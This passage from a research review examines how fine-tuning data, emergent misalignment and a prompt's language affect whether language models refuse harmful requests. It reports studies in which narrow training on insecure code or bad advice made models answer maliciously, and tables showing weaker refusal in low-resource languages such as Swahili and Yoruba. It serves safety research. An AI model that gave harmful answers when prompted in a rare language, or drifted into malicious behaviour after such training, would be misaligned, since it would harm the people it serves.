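| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The first version had mostly learned to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern more strongly.

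In the study of reasoning models, Zhang and colleagues found that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data cut the highest refusal rate on hard negatives from 55% to 12%, while the highest rate of unsafe answers to the test prompts rose from 2% to 7%. The harmless training examples came from the same collection as the hard negatives in the test, so the benefit may be smaller on other prompts. Experiments that vary the number of safety examples should also report the number of harmless ones, since changing either can affect both rates.

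### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Adding more fine-tuning data does not have to change safety in a consistent direction. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example drawn at random from one of two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails.

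After task training alone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 20% of harmful prompts, averaged over the seven tasks. Adding safety examples from Aegis lowered the rate to 7.5%, while adding the same number from BeaverTails raised it to 59%. The mathematics task had 7,168 training examples, so each mixture contained only about 72 safety examples. Yet the rate for that task was 5% with the Aegis examples and 68% with the BeaverTails examples.

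The researchers attribute the harm to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Their method, DataRx, picks examples that would correct the model's weaknesses. For each harmful prompt, it compares the model's current answer with the safe answer in the collection. It scores each answer by how much closer its activations are to those of typical refusals than to those of typical harmful answers, then chooses the prompts with the largest gap in favour of the safe answer. With BeaverTails examples chosen this way, the unsafe-answer rate was 14%. DataRx considered only refusals of harmful requests, whereas the random draw had no such restriction, so simple filtering may explain part of the improvement.

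*DataRx* also varied the proportion of safety data in the mathematics training. With random examples from BeaverTails, safety got worse as the proportion rose. With Aegis, a small amount helped greatly, but in some cases adding more raised the unsafe-answer rate again. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the narrow range of risks in the chosen examples. Safety improvements generally came with more over-refusal.

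Even within English, safety training on one wording can fail to transfer fully to another. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Training on a mixture of the two worked better than training on questions alone. Some of the failure in a new language could therefore come from differences in wording or format rather than from the language itself.

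### Losing safety through later training

Small amounts of later training can weaken refusal, even if the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 for ordinary instruction data, and *DataRx* found it for specialised tasks too. The damage varied widely by task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an unsafe-answer rate of 14% after training on English-to-Chinese translation and 31% after training on mathematics. Models that were less safe to begin with tended to lose more safety. Teaching a model a new language, such as Swahili, is also later training, so it could weaken the refusals that the model learned in English.

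There is less evidence on how the loss grows with the amount of harmless data. Gupta and colleagues provide a rough indication from comparison models trained on ordinary harmless prompts paired with the models' own answers. On a test of clearly harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's unsafe-answer rate rose from 1.1% to 6.8% after about 1,200 examples, and to 8.1% after about twice as much training. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 8.0% to 10.6% and then to 16.6%.

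Two amounts of fine-tuning data are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the results differed between tests. On jailbreaks, the smaller model's unsafe-answer rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after the first 1,200 harmless examples, then rose to 15.7% with more. Safety appears to decline gradually and unevenly, without a clear threshold.

### Emergent misalignment and sudden change

The best-known claims of a sudden loss of safe behaviour concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the prompts described the insecure code as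 educational.

Emergent misalignment differs somewhat from losing the ability to refuse. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found little sign of it on a standard set of harmful requests. Their misaligned models mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Emergent misalignment can show how abruptly fine-tuning changes a model, but the amount of data needed to cause it may differ from the amount needed to stop a model refusing.

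Some of the reported jumps happen during training rather than between amounts of data. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained only a very small set of added weights and tracked the direction in which these weights moved. At one point in a single training run, the direction turned abruptly, which Turner and colleagues took as a sign of a transition inside the model.

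Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They saw an abrupt turn at around step 200, after about 1,600 examples. But when they trained the same model on good advice and then on the risky advice again, the turn did not recur. Across the experiment, such internal changes did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour.

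A jump at step 200, even if real, does not establish a data threshold, because the model receives more weight updates as it sees more examples. Training on 500 examples several times might produce the same jump.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a smoother rise in misalignment. It compared misalignment with training loss, which falls as a model learns the bad examples. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that had learned the bad examples equally well but was much less misaligned. This result also concerns training progress rather than the amount of data.

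Recovery can look sudden as well. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code on secure code, and its misalignment almost disappeared within 35 steps, or 140 examples. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. Rao and colleagues also saw a rapid recovery, after 40 examples of good financial advice, but those answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Some of the apparent realignment may therefore have come from learning a different style of answer.

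Two studies varied the proportions of different kinds of data while keeping the total fixed. In OpenAI's mixtures of good and bad examples, each bad example replaced a good one, so the models could have started behaving maliciously because there were more bad examples, fewer good ones, or both.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% were correct. They report a clear threshold at 50% correct data, but they describe the effect of 10 to 25% incorrect data inconsistently, as insignificant in one passage and as a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers in another. Their graphs show a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off. For finance, health and law, the effect on moral behaviour became noticeable only above 75% incorrect data, and for code there was no effect. The study tested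 too few levels to distinguish a threshold from a steep slope.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), from the research group EleutherAI, ran the closest thing to a test of data quantity in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then trained new models on random subsets of the data. Training on 1% of the examples (59) produced little misalignment, but training on 5% (295) produced slightly more than training on the full set.

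Nearly all of the change thus took place within a fivefold increase in data. This looks abrupt, but the smaller set also gave the model much less training. Each step used 16 examples, so the model trained on 59 examples had only four steps, while the one trained on 295 had about 19. The training schedule took ten steps to build up to full-sized updates.

Paulo and colleagues separated the effect of the amount of data from that of the amount of training by repeating small sets until the number of updates matched that of the full run. They also estimated how strongly each example pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Repeating the most influential 1% of examples (59 of them) brought back most of the misalignment, while repeating the least influential 1% barely raised it. Whether 59 examples are enough therefore depends on which examples they are and how long the model trains on them.

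The choice of examples mattered for larger sets too. Models trained on different 5% subsets of the data had misalignment rates from 20% to 60%. When the researchers sorted the examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained on each separately, misalignment generally rose from the least influential group to the most. This suggests that more than a few powerful examples caused the misalignment, because otherwise most of the groups would have had little effect.

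The format of the data also changes the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that recasting bad advice as a coding task, or bad code as a request for advice, significantly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. The internal direction linked to misalignment also differed between datasets. Removing a direction found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. A threshold measured with one dataset may therefore not hold for another, even in the same model and language.

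## Does safety drop off below some amount of pretraining text in a language?

Safety is usually weaker in languages with little text, but the size of the drop varies so much between models that there is no single amount of text below which it begins. The best test would be to pretrain one model many times with different amounts of text in a language such as Swahili. The studies below instead test finished models with the same harmful requests in many languages. At best, they compare the results with a rough estimate of how much text each language has.

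### Refusal by resource level

Aziz and colleagues tested three small open models from 2024 on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful prompts, on average for each tier and in selected languages.

| Tier | Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Average of 10 | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% |
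| | English | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| | Polish | 87.6% | 94.9% | 80.6% |
| | Japanese | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Medium | Average of 7 | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% |
| | Arabic | 82.5% | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| | Korean | 77.3% | 88.3% | 50.5% |
| | Hindi | 66.3% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Low | Average of 6 | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| | Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| | Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |
| | Burmese | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
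| | Khmer | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |
| | Sinhala | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| | Yoruba | 43.5% | 66.6% | 20.8% |

The average refusal rate across the three models falls from 87.9% to 78.9% and then to 43.9%. The second fall is about four times as large as the first, but part of that difference comes from the percentage scale. If a model refuses whenever a normally distributed harmfulness score passes a cutoff, the three averages correspond to mean scores 1.17 and 0.80 standard deviations above the cutoff and 0.15 below it. The mean score therefore falls by 0.37 and then by 0.96 standard deviations, so the second fall is still 2.6 times as large as the first. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 2 for Llama, 3 for Qwen and 6 for Gemma.

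This could still be a steady decline if the low-resource languages have little enough text. If a typical high-resource language has ten times as much text as a typical medium-resource one, each tenfold reduction in text goes with a drop of 0.37 standard deviations. For the decline to continue at that rate, the low-resource languages would need to have about 400 times less text than the medium-resource ones. The middle of the medium tier is about 0.3% of Common Crawl, so a typical low-resource language would have to be a little under 0.001%. The tier averages don't show whether the low-resource languages are that rare. If they have more text than that, the decline does get steeper at the bottom, but this wouldn't by itself show that safety drops suddenly below some amount of text.

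Refusal rates in individual languages don't drop sharply below 0.1% either. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, almost as many as in Korean (88.3%), which is in the tier above. Llama's rates in Korean and Khmer were 6 points apart. Only Qwen had a wide gap, between 66.3% in Hindi and 43.5% in Yoruba. In Yoruba, it refused almost as large a share of harmless prompts.

The refusal ranking of the six low-resource languages differs considerably between models, which would be unexpected if a language's share of Common Crawl largely determined refusal. Swahili was second-worst for Qwen and best for Gemma, and the rank correlation between those two models across the six languages is −0.43. Six languages are too few for that figure to mean much, but it gives no sign of a common ordering. Llama also refused less often in Japanese, a high-resource language, than in six of the seven medium-resource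 languages.

Refusals of harmless prompts complicate the cutoff explanation, because they rose from about 1% in the high tier to 2% in the medium tier and 10% in the low tier. If scores had only shifted down for all prompts, these refusals would have fallen too. The scores may also have become more spread out in the low-resource languages, or the judge may have mistaken confused answers for refusals.

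The gap between the harmful and harmless averages, also in standard deviations, measures how well the models' behaviour distinguished the two kinds of prompt. It falls from about 3.5 to 2.9 and then to 1.1, so the second drop is again about three times the first. Yoruba accounts for much of the rise in refusals of harmless prompts, but without it they still average 6.5% in the low tier.

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the language. On IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, Qwen refused only 6.0%, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. Those rates are below each model's average for low-resource languages in the main test, although Indonesian has far more text than Swahili. Many of the IndoSafety prompts concern privacy, misinformation or local sensitivities, and are less obviously harmful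 than a request for a weapon. Refusal rates therefore depend partly on the prompts, and the amount of pretraining text at which a model reaches 50% refusal would change if the researchers used different ones.

### English detoxification in other languages

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) tested transfer more directly in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* by controlling the fine-tuning data. They used DPO to make models less toxic, meaning less likely to produce insults, threats or sexually explicit language. The training data was 25,000 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation and a toxic one. The models then continued toxic prompts in English and 16 other languages, 25 times per prompt. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score for each prompt.

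The English training reduced toxicity in the other languages too. The average score fell from 0.54 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 0.47 to 0.28 in Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere deliberately trained on 23 languages. It fell much less in Gemma 2 9B, by about 0.05.

To see what predicted transfer, Neplenbroek and colleagues calculated Spearman rank correlations between languages' changes in toxicity and their shares of Common Crawl. A negative correlation means that toxicity fell more in languages with more text.

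| Model | Correlation with Common Crawl share |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, before instruction tuning | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.30 |
| Aya 23 8B | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.04 |

The paper describes the correlations for the Gemma and Llama models as moderate and statistically significant. But if each language counts once, 16 languages are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 from chance. In a separate test of whether English training against stereotypes carried over to other languages, the correlation with each language's share of Common Crawl was negative for some models and positive for others.

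The two Aya models may differ from the others because their developer, Cohere, deliberately trained them on text in nearly all the tested languages. Of the 16, only Swedish is missing from Aya's list of 23. Common Crawl is probably a poor guide to how much text in each language these models received. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the calculation with a better proxy, each language's share of the Aya Collection, which was part of the models' training data. The correlations were near zero (−0.10 and 0.08). Once a model has been trained on a reasonable amount of text in a language, more may add little to transfer.

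These results cannot locate a threshold, because a rank correlation is the same for a sudden drop as for a gradual decline if the languages come in the same order. The toxicity test also included none of the six languages in Aziz and colleagues' lowest tier, where refusal fell most. Its results do suggest that the amount of text can matter even among fairly well-resourced languages, which fits a gradual effect better than a single drop among the languages with the least text.

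### Models that are less safe in English

Some models are least safe in English, the language with the most text. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 prompts in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They collected ten answers to each prompt in each language, about 1.9 million in total. For 22 of the configurations, the rate of unsafe answers was highest in English.

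The 61 configurations come from 16 models, most of them run at four settings that control how random the answers are, so the 61 are not independent cases. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16.

The pattern depended more on the developer than on the language. It appeared in all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect if safety depended on the amount of pretraining text in a language. Averaged over the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's rate was only about 3% overall, so its differences between languages were small.

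Most of Grok's gap came from the models that don't reason before answering. They gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali, while the reasoning models did so for 10.0% and 6.8%. On a second set of prompts in ten languages, English was again the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, this time including eight more from GPT.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and the method estimates the two separately. In this case the "students" are models and the "questions" are harmful prompts. The probability that model *j* gives a safe answer to prompt *i* in language *L* is:

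$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β. The language as a whole adds γ to that difficulty, and the particular prompt in that language adds a further τ. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. The factor α sets how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

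Suppose θ is 1, β is 0 and α is 2. The probability of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the probability there is σ(1), or 73%. For a Swahili prompt with a τ of 1, it would be 27%. The same overall difference between two languages could therefore come from a small weakness on every prompt or a large one on a few.

The prompt-specific problems were most common in the two languages with the least text. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than in English by more than the language's general effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, where more prompts got safe answers on some attempts and unsafe ones on others. That would happen if more prompts lay close to a cutoff.

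To test the statistical model, the researchers left out one language at a time and fitted it to the other nine. The average AUC for telling safe answers from unsafe ones in the missing language was 0.875, compared with 0.701 when using only each language model's overall safety record. Knowing which language model is answering and how hard the prompt is in English is therefore a good basis for predicting which answers will be safer in an unseen language. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. It would be just as high if the method had overestimated safety in Swahili by the same amount for every prompt, so the result does not rule out a general drop in safety in a rare language.

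### The same language in different models

Neuwinger and colleagues cover the most languages. They filled prompt templates with harmful details and gave every model the same requests in English and 59 other languages. The English unsafe-answer rates below come from these templates, not from the 200 original prompts.

| Language | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.3-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
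|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| French | 0.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Chinese | 0.4% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Greek | 0.3% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 24.4% | 0.8% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 3.4% |
| Amharic | 0.6% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| Hausa | 0.8% | 5.8% | 11.0% | 21.8% | 11.1% |
| Yoruba | 0.7% | 4.1% | 16.0% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
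| Zulu | 1.2% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 15.2% | 9.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to an average of 0.4% of the translated prompts, and Zulu was the only language in which the rate exceeded 1%. It refused only 3.5% of the harmless prompts, so its low rate was not the result of refusing everything. On a second set of 500 prompts, most of them jailbreaks, it gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the translations but refused 17% of harmless prompts. Its rates of unsafe answers were slightly higher in the African languages, but far too low to suggest that safety collapsed.

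Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the original English prompts, but 13.7% of its answers to the translated prompts were unsafe. This increase doesn't closely follow resource level. Greek, a medium-resource language, had more than three times the unsafe-answer rate of Amharic, a low-resource one. Llama-3.3-70B was about as unsafe in Japanese (14.5%) as in Yoruba (16.0%). Aziz and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and the smaller Llama model they tested was also weak in Japanese, so the problem probably lies in the Llama models rather than the test.

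Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open model from Switzerland, comes closest to showing a drop-off. Its failure rate was below 4% in most of the 60 languages but reached 8.4% in Swahili, 9.0% in Zulu, 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba. With local people, places and events in place of generic details, the rate rose to 38.6% in Hausa but was zero in many European languages.

Apertus also refused fewer harmless prompts in the same languages. It refused 33.0% in English, 3.1% in Yoruba, 0.6% in Zulu and none in Hausa. Refusal in general, and not just the ability to recognise harm, seems to have transferred poorly to these languages. Some languages fall in between. In Irish, the unsafe-answer rate was 5.0% and the refusal rate for harmless prompts was 13.1%. In Welsh, the rates were 6.8% and 7.1%. A steep but gradual decline in safety as pretraining text decreases would therefore explain the results as well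 as a sudden drop below some amount.

These differences are hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold, such as 0.1% of Common Crawl. Yoruba's share of the web is the same for every model, yet the unsafe-answer rate on identical Yoruba prompts ranged from 0.7% to 16.8% across models. Qwen's developer may have collected more Yoruba text than the others, which could put Qwen above a threshold that the other models fall below. Or the threshold may depend on the model. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies, larger models could learn facts that appeared less often. But size alone does not explain the safety results, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did much worse than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

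### Translation errors and garbled answers

Bad translations could create a false drop-off in safety if they are more common in languages with little text. Aziz and colleagues translated their prompts with Google Translate. To check the translations, they translated them back into English and scored how similar the meaning was to the original, from 0 to 100. Harmful prompts scored between 88 (Khmer) and 94 (Sinhala) in the low-resource languages, and mostly between 93 and 96 in the others.

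That difference is too small and irregular to explain the fall in refusal. Thai scored 90, lower than every low-resource language except Khmer, but Qwen refused 81.5% of harmful prompts in Thai and 22.9% in Swahili. Gemma refused 86.2% of the same Swahili prompts. However, back-translation can miss wording that sounds strange to a native speaker, and some models may handle such wording better than others.

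Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of their prompts. About 11% had noticeable problems, although the dataset's creators had described the translations as native. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but some of the most extreme values came from serious errors. One Bengali prompt changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up, and another replaced illegal drugs with medicine. A model that answers such a prompt helpfully may be marked unsafe because the original English request was harmful.

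In the 60-language test, a model translated the templates, and people checked a sample in only 11 languages, none of them African. The one Greek rater gave the wording an average of 3.4 out of 5 for naturalness, the lowest of the 11 languages. Less natural wording may have contributed to Olmo's high unsafe-answer rate in Greek, but it can't be the whole reason, because Qwen's rate on the same prompts was 0.3%.

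Garbled answers can raise or lower a model's measured safety. They lower its refusal rate if the judge does not count them as refusals, which may be why Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic. It refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, 5.4%, as one might expect if it could not understand either kind.

An unsafe-answer rate can make a model look safer than it is in a language it knows poorly, because garbled answers seldom contain usable harmful advice. Neuwinger and colleagues ran the 200-prompt test before they introduced a filter for garbled answers. Olmo's low rate in Amharic may therefore reflect poor Amharic rather than good safety, especially since it refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts in that language. If so, unsafe answers could be most common in languages that a model knows well enough to give harmful help but not well enough to refuse reliably, and less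 common in the rarest languages. A test that measured only unsafe answers could then completely miss the loss of refusal.

Failure to understand the language does not explain Grok's results. Zhang and colleagues used a second model to look for answers in which Grok had failed to understand the language, and it flagged 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing them raised the unsafe-answer rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English.

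### Unknown training data

Common Crawl can be a very poor guide to how much text in each language a model was trained on. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that just over 5% of Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens were in about 30 languages other than English. Those languages make up more than half of Common Crawl. Meta may also have reduced some languages' shares more than others.

The same share of pretraining data can also mean different amounts of text. A language that makes up 0.01% of the data has 800 million tokens in a corpus of 8 trillion, the size used for Gemma 2 9B, and 1.5 billion in a corpus of 15 trillion. If transfer depends on the number of tokens, two models with the same share of a language could fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

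Multilingual fine-tuning may also explain some of the differences between models. Meta instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, the model refused an average of 69% of harmful prompts in those two languages and 70% in the other five medium-resource languages. General instruction tuning in a language therefore seems to have made little difference to this model's refusals, although Meta may have included few refusals in the Hindi and Thai data. Cohere did use multilingual safety data for Aya Expanse. The closed models, and open models with secret training data such as Qwen3.5, could also have been trained on undisclosed safety examples in languages such as Yoruba.

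Olmo and Apertus are better suited to this question because their developers have published the training data. Researchers could count the tokens in each language, plot unsafe answers against those counts, and check which languages appeared in the safety fine-tuning. The plot would still compare languages, such as Greek and Amharic, that differ in much more than the amount of text.

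## Do languages come to share representations suddenly during pretraining?

Comparing finished models can't show how any representations shared by Swahili and English developed, so researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during pretraining, or train small models on data they fully control. In these studies, sharing mostly grows gradually, although it can rise steeply inside a model before the model's answers change much. The timing could matter for safety because, if refusal training in English transfers to Swahili through shared representations, a sudden start to sharing could produce a threshold in transfer.

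### From copying words to translating them

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. English made up half the text, and French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese made up 6.25% each. They did not deliberately add translated texts, but the data contained a few matching sentences by chance.

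They tested whether each checkpoint could translate single words. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word to translate, such as the English "dance" into German. The model learned to copy before it learned to translate. After 9.5 billion tokens, it repeated words correctly 94% of the time and scored above 90% on tests of subject-verb agreement in six European languages. But when asked to translate, it often repeated the source word or one of the examples. These copies made up as much as 56% of its answers during a plateau from about 7 to 15 billion tokens.

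Copying a word sometimes gives the right translation. For example, "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. The researchers therefore looked separately at word pairs with no tokens in common, which the model can't translate by copying. The model first got some of these right at around 11 billion tokens of pretraining, and the researchers used that point to separate a copying phase from a translation phase.

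That line marks the first success, not a jump. Wrong copies then declined steadily, and accuracy rose gradually to 32.1% at the end of the run, after 37 billion tokens. The model also kept losing words it had learned. It translated 57.8% of the 7,200 word pairs correctly at at least one checkpoint, far more than at the end.

The change inside the model was steeper. Körner and colleagues inserted the middle layers from each checkpoint between the bottom and top layers of the final model. If the hybrid translated well, the middle layers must already have contained usable shared representations, even if the rest of the model at that checkpoint couldn't yet use them. From about 10 billion tokens on, the hybrids translated better than the ordinary checkpoints. The hybrids' accuracy rose steeply and then flattened, reaching 90% of the final model's score by 18.8 billion tokens and 98% by 25 billion.

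The rise from the first translations to 90% therefore took less than one doubling of the data, from 11 to 18.8 billion tokens. That looks like a threshold for practical purposes, though it was not a single step, since about 40 checkpoints lie in that range. How steep the rise looks also depends on the length of the run, because the 90% is relative to the final model's score. The hybrid had to reach that score by the end, when all its parts came from the final model. EuroLLM 1.7B, a model of similar size trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 61.1% on the same test. In a longer run, the 90% mark would probably come later and the rise would look less steep.

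Körner and colleagues set one boundary for the whole model rather than one for each language, but their results imply that translation starts earlier for some pairs of languages than for others. The model translated words with shared tokens sooner, and Spanish and Portuguese share many. Chinese shares none of the tested words with the languages written in the Latin alphabet, so translation between them could not begin before about 11 billion tokens. By then the model had seen roughly 690 million tokens each of Chinese and Portuguese, so the difference in timing came from the overlap between languages, not the amount of text.

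The amount of text was also a poor predictor of when the model learned to translate individual words. The researchers counted how often the source word, its translation and the two together had appeared before the model first translated a pair correctly. These counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when that happened. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, by contrast, how often a fact appeared largely determined whether a model learned it.

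### Sudden losses in BLOOM

Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, followed BLOOM, an open model trained on many more natural languages, 46 in total. BLOOM's developers released checkpoints for several sizes, and the study used the versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

For each language, the researchers found the 50 neurons (single numbers among a layer's activations) that best revealed a grammatical feature, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. They then counted how many of the 50 two languages shared. The smallest model has 1,024 neurons per layer, so two random sets of 50 would share two or three on average. A much larger overlap suggests that the model handles the feature the same way in both languages.

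The researchers expected the overlap to grow steadily, but it did so only in the largest model. In the smallest model, it fell to almost nothing at the last checkpoint, after 600,000 training steps. In the middle-sized model, it collapsed at 400,000 steps and later recovered.

These drops are the most abrupt changes in any of the checkpoint studies, but they are weak evidence about how languages come to share representations. The same checkpoints also did worse in English, so the whole model had degraded. Wang and colleagues say that random variation or an error in saving the checkpoints may have caused the drops. They had already discarded several released checkpoints as duplicates, which makes an error more plausible. On the other hand, researchers had earlier seen a similar drop in XLM-R, another multilingual model.

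The evidence for steady growth in the largest model is no stronger, because it comes from only four checkpoints. In the smaller models, neighbouring checkpoints are mostly about 50 billion tokens apart, so the entire shift from copying to translation in *Copy First, Translate Later* would fit between two of them.

The BLOOM study also tested whether sharing representations matters for transfer. The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint on English examples of two tasks, labelling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested each checkpoint in other languages. Checkpoints and language pairs with more neuron overlap transferred better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.72. The collapsed checkpoints must account for some of this correlation, because they had almost no overlap and performed close to chance. But the largest model never collapsed, and its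 correlations were still 0.57 and 0.53. Overlap and transfer could also both have risen because the model was improving at everything.

### Separate clusters in a toy world

Real languages differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate what makes a model share representations between them. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) instead uses artificial languages based on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board, and a game can be written as a list of moves. Each language has its own token for every move, so the same game can be written in many languages, just as the same event can be reported in English or Swahili. The model reads the moves so far and predicts a legal next move in the same language.

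A model has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves. The researchers trained a probe, a small network that reads the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations. They trained it on games in one language and tested it on games in another. The probe should still work if the model represents the board the same way in both.

A model trained on two languages with no tokens in common did not come to share representations between them. The probe got 53% of squares right in the second language, compared with about 97% in the language it was trained on. With 20 or 100 languages, the model grouped them into clusters, and a probe trained on one language worked well on others in the same cluster but poorly on those outside it. The 20 languages had the same structure and about the same amount of data, so chance differences between training runs probably determined which ones clustered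 together. Two real languages with equal resource levels could therefore differ in how closely a model ties them to English.

Having a few tokens in common was enough for the languages to share representations. Hua and colleagues called these anchor tokens and varied their number. They also tried harder pairs of languages, in which the second language splits a move into one to three tokens or writes it as a column and a row. The table gives the probe's accuracy in the second language, averaged over three training runs.

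| Second language | No shared tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per move | 53% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| One to three tokens per move | 47% | 47% | 73% | 97% |
| Column and row | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |

The averages may hide sudden changes in individual runs. Two runs at 97% and one at 53% would average 82%, the figure for one shared token in the first row. If so, each model either joined the languages or didn't, and extra shared tokens raised the chance of joining. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments on addition. But all three runs could equally have been near 82%.

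Two languages can also come to share representations through a third. When languages B and C had no tokens in common but each shared two with language A, the probe reached 90% between B and C. Real languages share numerals, names and loanwords, so few pairs in a model's training data may be completely unconnected. That could explain why the model in *Copy First, Translate Later* learned to translate between Chinese and German words with no tokens in common, while the plain Othello models represented their languages separately.

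Aligning two languages' representations did not make new skills transfer between them. Hua and colleagues trained models only on games that began with the same three moves, which left them weak at other games. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary games in one language, which is comparable to safety fine-tuning in English. When the two languages shared eight tokens, their representations were well aligned, but performance in the second language got worse.

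Skills did transfer when the model read moves in either language but wrote its predictions in one shared set of tokens. For the simplest pair, the second language then improved as much as the one used in fine-tuning. Separate outputs seem to have blocked transfer in the earlier models. A language model that answers Swahili prompts in Swahili also has separate outputs, but real languages overlap far more than the Othello languages did, and the Othello models used fewer than 180 tokens. BLOOM transferred well enough on tasks whose labels were the same in every language.

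### Formulas for how one language helps another

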